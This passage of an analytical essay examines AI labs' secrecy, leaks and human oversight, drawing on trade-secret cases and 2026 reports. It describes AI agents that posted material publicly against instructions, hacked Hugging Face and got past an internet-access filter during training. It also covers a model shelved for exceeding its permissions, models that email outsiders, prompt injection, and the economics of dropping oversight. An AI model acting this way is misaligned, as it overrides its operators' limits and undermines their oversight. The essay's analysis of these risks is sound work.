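Employees have taken secrets from human-run AI projects in much the same way. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the files concerned the hardware and software of data centres for training large AI models. Ding founded a company in China and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office.

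In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. Business Today (2026) reports a sentence of 12 months minus one day and more than $189,000 in restitution.

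Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's finding that the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding continued for about a year inside Google, one of the world's largest technology companies. According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text into a notes application and saving it as PDF files. This should worry other laboratories, because a more careful thief might never have been caught.

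Google had already lost files from its self-driving car project to Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left to start a company that Uber then bought. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump later pardoned him. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, also sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

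Firms find it harder to win a case against a competitor that has only hired their employees. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by former xAI employees but not by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

A researcher can also pass on a lot without taking any files. She may remember that an expensive experiment failed, which could save her new employer months of work. Almeling and colleagues read 394 decisions and found only two that concerned this kind of knowledge by name, though they warn that courts often discuss it without using the legal term. California, where many leading AI laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Barrera and Waldman cite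 this rule to explain why Silicon Valley firms have had faster staff turnover, less secrecy and more rapid innovation than similar firms in Massachusetts.

### What fewer insiders would achieve

Ding and Levandowski both wanted to run their own companies. Bostrom wrote only about disgruntled employees, but his argument also applies to ambitious ones, because an AI worker need not want a career. A competitor also can't hire a copy away with a higher salary. If copies serve their project, leaks by employees, the most common kind in the court records, would largely disappear.

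Reducing the number of people who know a secret helps even if some remain. Suppose each of $n$ people has a probability $p$ of leaking it within a year, and outsiders have a probability $q$ of stealing it. If these events are independent, the chance that the secret survives the year is

$$(1-p)^n(1-q)$$

Suppose $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 30%. The secret then has a 26% chance of surviving with 100 people and a 63% chance with ten. Removing the last ten people raises the chance only to 70%, because outsiders still have a 30% chance of learning the secret. A human-run project would therefore get most of the benefit if AI did most of the work and only a few people knew the important methods.

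A project can also control the information each AI worker has. It can start a copy with only the files needed for one job, record every file the copy opens, and delete the copy afterwards. Employers can limit their staff's access too, but an engineer who leaves still remembers what she has seen.

These limits would also hinder the project, because a copy that sees only its own files can't build on what the others have found. Strict secrecy would make it less likely that anyone connected two notes like those about the repeated month of data and the suspiciously good result. The records are also useful only if someone reads them, and the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face showed how much work that can take.

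AI workers could also reduce leaks through suppliers. A project that can do its own accounting, software and chip design needs to tell fewer outside companies about its plans, though it still has to buy chips and electricity. But if a firm rents its AI workers from another laboratory, that supplier may process nearly everything the firm knows. A project can avoid this only by running its own model on its own computers.

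A project without people would also lose the telephone calls that Schrader's steel managers found useful. AI agents could trade information with agents elsewhere, but the project would have to decide deliberately what to disclose in each trade. As Bostrom's cycling comparison suggests, a project with a long lead might not need those conversations, but one that still needed ideas from others could fall behind by keeping silent.

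### A workforce in one file

Ding's files described how Google built its computing systems, but he would still have needed engineers to build something similar. A thief who copied the weights of an advanced AI model would also get the engineers' skill. In a human firm, that skill is spread across thousands of people, and much of it is impossible to write down. In an AI project, it would be in a file that anyone with enough chips could run.

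*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, including bribery, break-ins and software flaws. It also defined five levels of security, the highest intended to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. An AI-run project could presumably take both measures further than a human laboratory.

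Laboratories have strengthened their defences since then. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. This works because the weights take up so much space. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which would take about three months to send over a connection limited to one megabit a second. A page explaining the most important idea behind a model's training would take a fraction of a second. Weights may therefore be easier to guard than ideas, especially against outsiders who have to send them over a network.

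Attackers have improved too. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a laboratory has to consider that its own AI workers, as well as human spies, might steal its secrets. Making those workers loyal would only partly help, because a rival could send its own loyal AI agents.

If the project replaces a stolen model within a few months, the thief soon has an outdated workforce, though one that can help build the model's successor. The theft would be worse if developers learned to merge the experience of all their copies into one set of weights, as Patel imagines, because the stolen file would then contain much of what the project had learned on the job, including which experiments had failed.

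### Leaks through customers and AI agents

A competitor can distil a model without stealing it, by becoming a customer and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same month OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accused and have an interest in tighter restrictions on them, and neither showed how much the copying had improved those laboratories' models.

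If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3. That is far too little to replace a model's basic training, but it could teach an already capable model how to plan a long task or use tools. Anthropic said the three laboratories were seeking such skills.

Loyal workers can't prevent distillation, because the model is doing what its customers pay for. A project could refuse to sell its best model, or sell only a weaker version, but it would then earn less money to spend on chips, which was Christiano's objection to hoarding technology. Human firms have a similar problem with reverse engineering, but a distilled model acquires some of the original's working skill, while a competitor that takes apart a car doesn't acquire the people who designed it.

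AI agents can also disclose things that no customer has asked for. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had gone against its instructions by posting material to public GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An agent with no grievance or bribe might still leak a secret because publishing it seems the quickest way to finish a task. Such a mistake can spread the secret further than bribery would, since a bribed employee normally tells only the competitor who is paying.

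Outsiders can cause such mistakes deliberately by hiding instructions in a web page or code that an AI agent is likely to read. If the project sells the same model to the public, a rival can buy access and test tricks until one works. That trick may then work on many of the project's own copies, because they share the same weaknesses. Human employees can be tricked too, but they don't all have the same weakness.

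### Catching up without a leak

One rough measure of how quickly AI advances spread is the gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Bostrom found leads of one to sixty months for earlier strategic technologies, so this gap is near the short end of his range.

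The gap could be short even if secrets leak slowly, because developers of open models read the same published research as everyone else, buy improved chips, and use AI to speed up their own work. They also learn where to look when a competitor announces that something can be done. Schrader cites an earlier survey of 650 research managers, most of whom said that competitors could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation within a reasonable time and for considerably less than the innovator had spent.

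This limits what better secrecy can achieve. Suppose that a rival obtains a discovery either through a leak or by finding it independently, and that each happens at random at a steady rate. If the rival takes $T$ months on average and a fraction $f$ of its discoveries arrive through leaks, then stopping every leak would lengthen the average delay to

$$\frac{T}{1-f}$$

If the delay $T$ is four months and half of the discoveries arrive through leaks, stopping all leaks would double the delay to eight months. If only a tenth arrive through leaks, the delay would rise to less than four and a half months. Nobody has measured this share, $f$, for AI laboratories. It is probably higher for a training method that took years to find than for an improvement that every laboratory is already trying to make.

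The four months could also misstate the gap between projects. An open developer may train its model to do well on the tests used in the comparison, which makes it look closer to the leader than it is in ordinary work. A closed laboratory may use a model internally for months before selling it, so its real lead could be longer than the public can see, and an AI-run project that sold nothing might have no visible lead.

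### Who would report wrongdoing?

Employees sometimes reveal secrets that the public ought to know. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought about 17% of them to light, more than either auditors or the stock market regulator did.

AI laboratories may depend on such people even more, because few outsiders can see what they are doing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection for people who raise concerns. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few who could hold these companies to account.

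Replacing employees with loyal AI would weaken this check. If each of 100 insiders had a 1% chance of reporting a serious crime within a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. With ten insiders, the chance would fall to about 10%. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI that obeys a few leaders could remove that need.

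AI workers might report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or journalists about apparent fraud when it had the means to do so and instructions to act boldly. But a project would be reluctant to use agents that might send confidential files to a newspaper because they wrongly suspected fraud. Training them never to contact outsiders would prevent this, but it would also stop them from reporting real wrongdoing. The July incident, in which no agent alerted a human, gives little reason to expect them to speak up unprompted.

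A project could instead let its AI agents report to independent auditors with access to its records. Each auditor could leak a secret, but ten auditors would add much less risk than thousands of employees. The auditors would also be far more likely than ordinary employees to report a crime, if the people running the project could not choose them or decide what they saw.

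## How much do the humans in charge slow an AI project?

A human auditor with access to all of a project's records still needs time to read them, and AI workers that need her approval have to wait. Bostrom expected the limits of human organisations to apply to an AI project for as long as people operate it. People still operated the leading projects in 2026, and there is now some evidence of how much this slowed them.

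### What a fifth of the work can do

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours. AI then does 80 hours' worth of it ten times faster, while people do the other 20 at their old speed. The job now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law applies here too, with slow human steps in place of steps that have to happen in order. An AI a hundred times faster than people would finish the job in 20.8 hours, and no AI could finish it in under 20, because the human steps take that long. People account for 71% of the 28 hours, so halving their time would cut the total to 18 hours, while doubling the AI's speed would cut it only to 24.

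The calculation assumes that the project does one job at a time. If AI starts the next job while people are still checking the last one, the project can finish a job every 20 hours. That is five times the original rate, although each job still takes 28 hours from start to finish. At that point the people's work limits the rate, so the project could speed up by adding people but not by adding AI copies.

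It also assumes that the human part stays at 20 hours. If that part is checking, it may grow, because AI can produce much more to check. If it doubled to 40 hours, the job would take 48 hours and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.1.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where code review became the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

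Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and adjust for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times. Pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

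The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

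If the shares and the volume start from the same months, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So the company met its target by letting most of the extra work through with little or no careful human attention.

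This did no obvious damage, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. But that share is a crude measure of quality, because it catches changes that break something quickly and misses code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

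The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues say its results are better read as an upper bound than as typical. In older parts of its code, the gain from AI was about 12%, too small to distinguish from no gain.

Review has also become less common in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers GitHub repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect differences in which contributors use AI more than differences in how reviewers treat the code. But among the heaviest users of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

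### From code to finished software

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before there is a product that anyone can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through successive kinds of AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

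Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including AI agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (bundles of related changes) and opened about 150% more pull requests. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one ingredient can replace another. At zero, the two must go together in fixed proportions, like a left and a right shoe. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights makes output

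$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is what AI helps to produce, $H$ is the human effort, and both start at 1. Raising $A$ to 2.8, the measured increase in commits, raises output by 24%. Raising it without limit raises output by only 26%. If human effort also grew by half, output would rise by 80%.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since a developer who gets more done may put more into each release instead of making more of them. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may only be able to try so many. The second explanation would not apply to an AI laboratory that improves its own training methods, because it doesn't have to find customers for each improvement.

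### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories have published their own figures, but no outsider has checked most of them, and the companies have reasons to look both advanced and careful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become the bottleneck, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude now reviews every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, but people still decide which problems are worth working on.

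Research has sped up far less than coding. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If eight times as much code meant that coding went eight times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had made up less than 57% of research time. But much of the extra code is probably worth less than what engineers wrote before.

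In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where no human is involved. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, people still run the project and now supervise some of the work they used to do.

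The humans in charge of an AI project can't supervise it closely. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion decisions they made in August. If a person needed ten seconds to check each decision, that month's work would have kept about 17,000 people busy full time. Software does the checking instead. One monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. People therefore delay very little of this work, but they depend on the monitors to pick out the transcripts that most need human review.

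Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's figures, people had to intervene in over half of the company's successful AI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. How much this slows the work depends on how long each intervention takes. If half of all six-hour tasks need ten minutes of help each, one person can support 72 agents. If they need an hour each, one person can support only 12, and a project with 30,000 agents would need 2,500 people on duty.

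### Does faster research feed on itself?

A delay in AI research could matter more than a delay in other work because better AI can help to build still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would become strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their simplest usable version, progress keeps speeding up if

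$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a model needs less computing to reach a given ability, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

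The researchers assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the first ratio 1. They put the last term at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. If the true gain was less than twofold, as Anthropic's August report implies for its research as a whole, the figure is less than about 4.5% a point.

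The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would be enough but a twofold gain would not. The effect of each point is probably also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

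If people kept a fixed part of the work, this loop would weaken as AI improved. In the 100-hour job, when AI is ten times as fast as people, making it another 1% faster speeds up the whole job by about 0.3%. When AI is a hundred times as fast, another 1% speeds up the job by only 0.04%. A project could avoid this slowdown by handing the last fifth of the work to AI, and the temptation to do so would grow with every improvement in its models.

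### Limits outside the project

Experiments would take just as long with loyal workers and no human managers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. Economists have tried to work out to what extent extra thinking could replace experiments, but they have no clear answer. If half of the job's 20 slow hours were spent waiting for an experiment, giving all the human work to an AI that is ten times as fast would cut the job from 28 hours to 19, rather than to 10.

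Chips and electricity also take time to obtain, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Laws that delayed the sale of new models would leave laboratories with less money for computing. An AI-run project would face all of these limits too, so it could gain less by doing without people.

### Stopping work for lack of trust

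Review slows a project a little every day, but in 2026 distrust of AI workers stopped some work completely. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that for two weeks the company had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also said in August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

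OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an AI agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to AI agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

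On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

Delays like these are agency costs, and they may be larger with AI than with people because copies of an AI share the same faults. An owner who catches one copy misbehaving may have to stop them all, whereas an employer who suspects one accountant can suspend him and keep the rest of the department working.

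Two weeks is about 4% of a year, or an eighth of the four months by which Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones. But the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and nobody outside the company knows how much progress it lost. A shelved model can't earn money from customers, though what its developers learned from building it may still help with the next one.

### Passing friction or lasting price?

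One view is that people slow AI projects only until models improve. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and others who think people must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first side and instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

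Several of the figures support this view. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the company that He and colleagues studied cut back human review with no visible rise in faulty changes. Humans may also soon stop choosing what to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is on a path where companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 while people keep control of the direction. For now, though, Imas and colleagues find steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work.

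The opposing view is that oversight will keep slowing projects even as models improve, and that dropping it is risky. People check AI work partly to catch mistakes, which better models will make less often, and partly to find out whether the models are pursuing the right goals. The second task may not get easier as models improve, because a better model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. It can also do more harm when it goes wrong. If errors become ten times rarer but each does ten times as much damage, checking is as useful as before.

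The two views fit different kinds of decision. For routine code, where a test can show whether a change works, human review will probably slow a project only temporarily. The studies of pull requests and releases mostly concern this kind of work. It is harder to hand over decisions about what a model may access, whether to trust it with training its successor, and when to release it. The pauses and the shelved release involved decisions of this kind, and better models had not made them unnecessary, since the models OpenAI stopped were its most capable.

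A project might still take the risk of dropping oversight. Suppose oversight slows the project by one month a year and prevents an incident that would set it back six months. Dropping oversight then speeds the project up on average if the chance of such an incident is below one in six a year. That calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, such as the damage that OpenAI's AI agents did to Hugging Face. A project that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to drop oversight too early, especially if a rival has already done so and is gaining a month on it every year.
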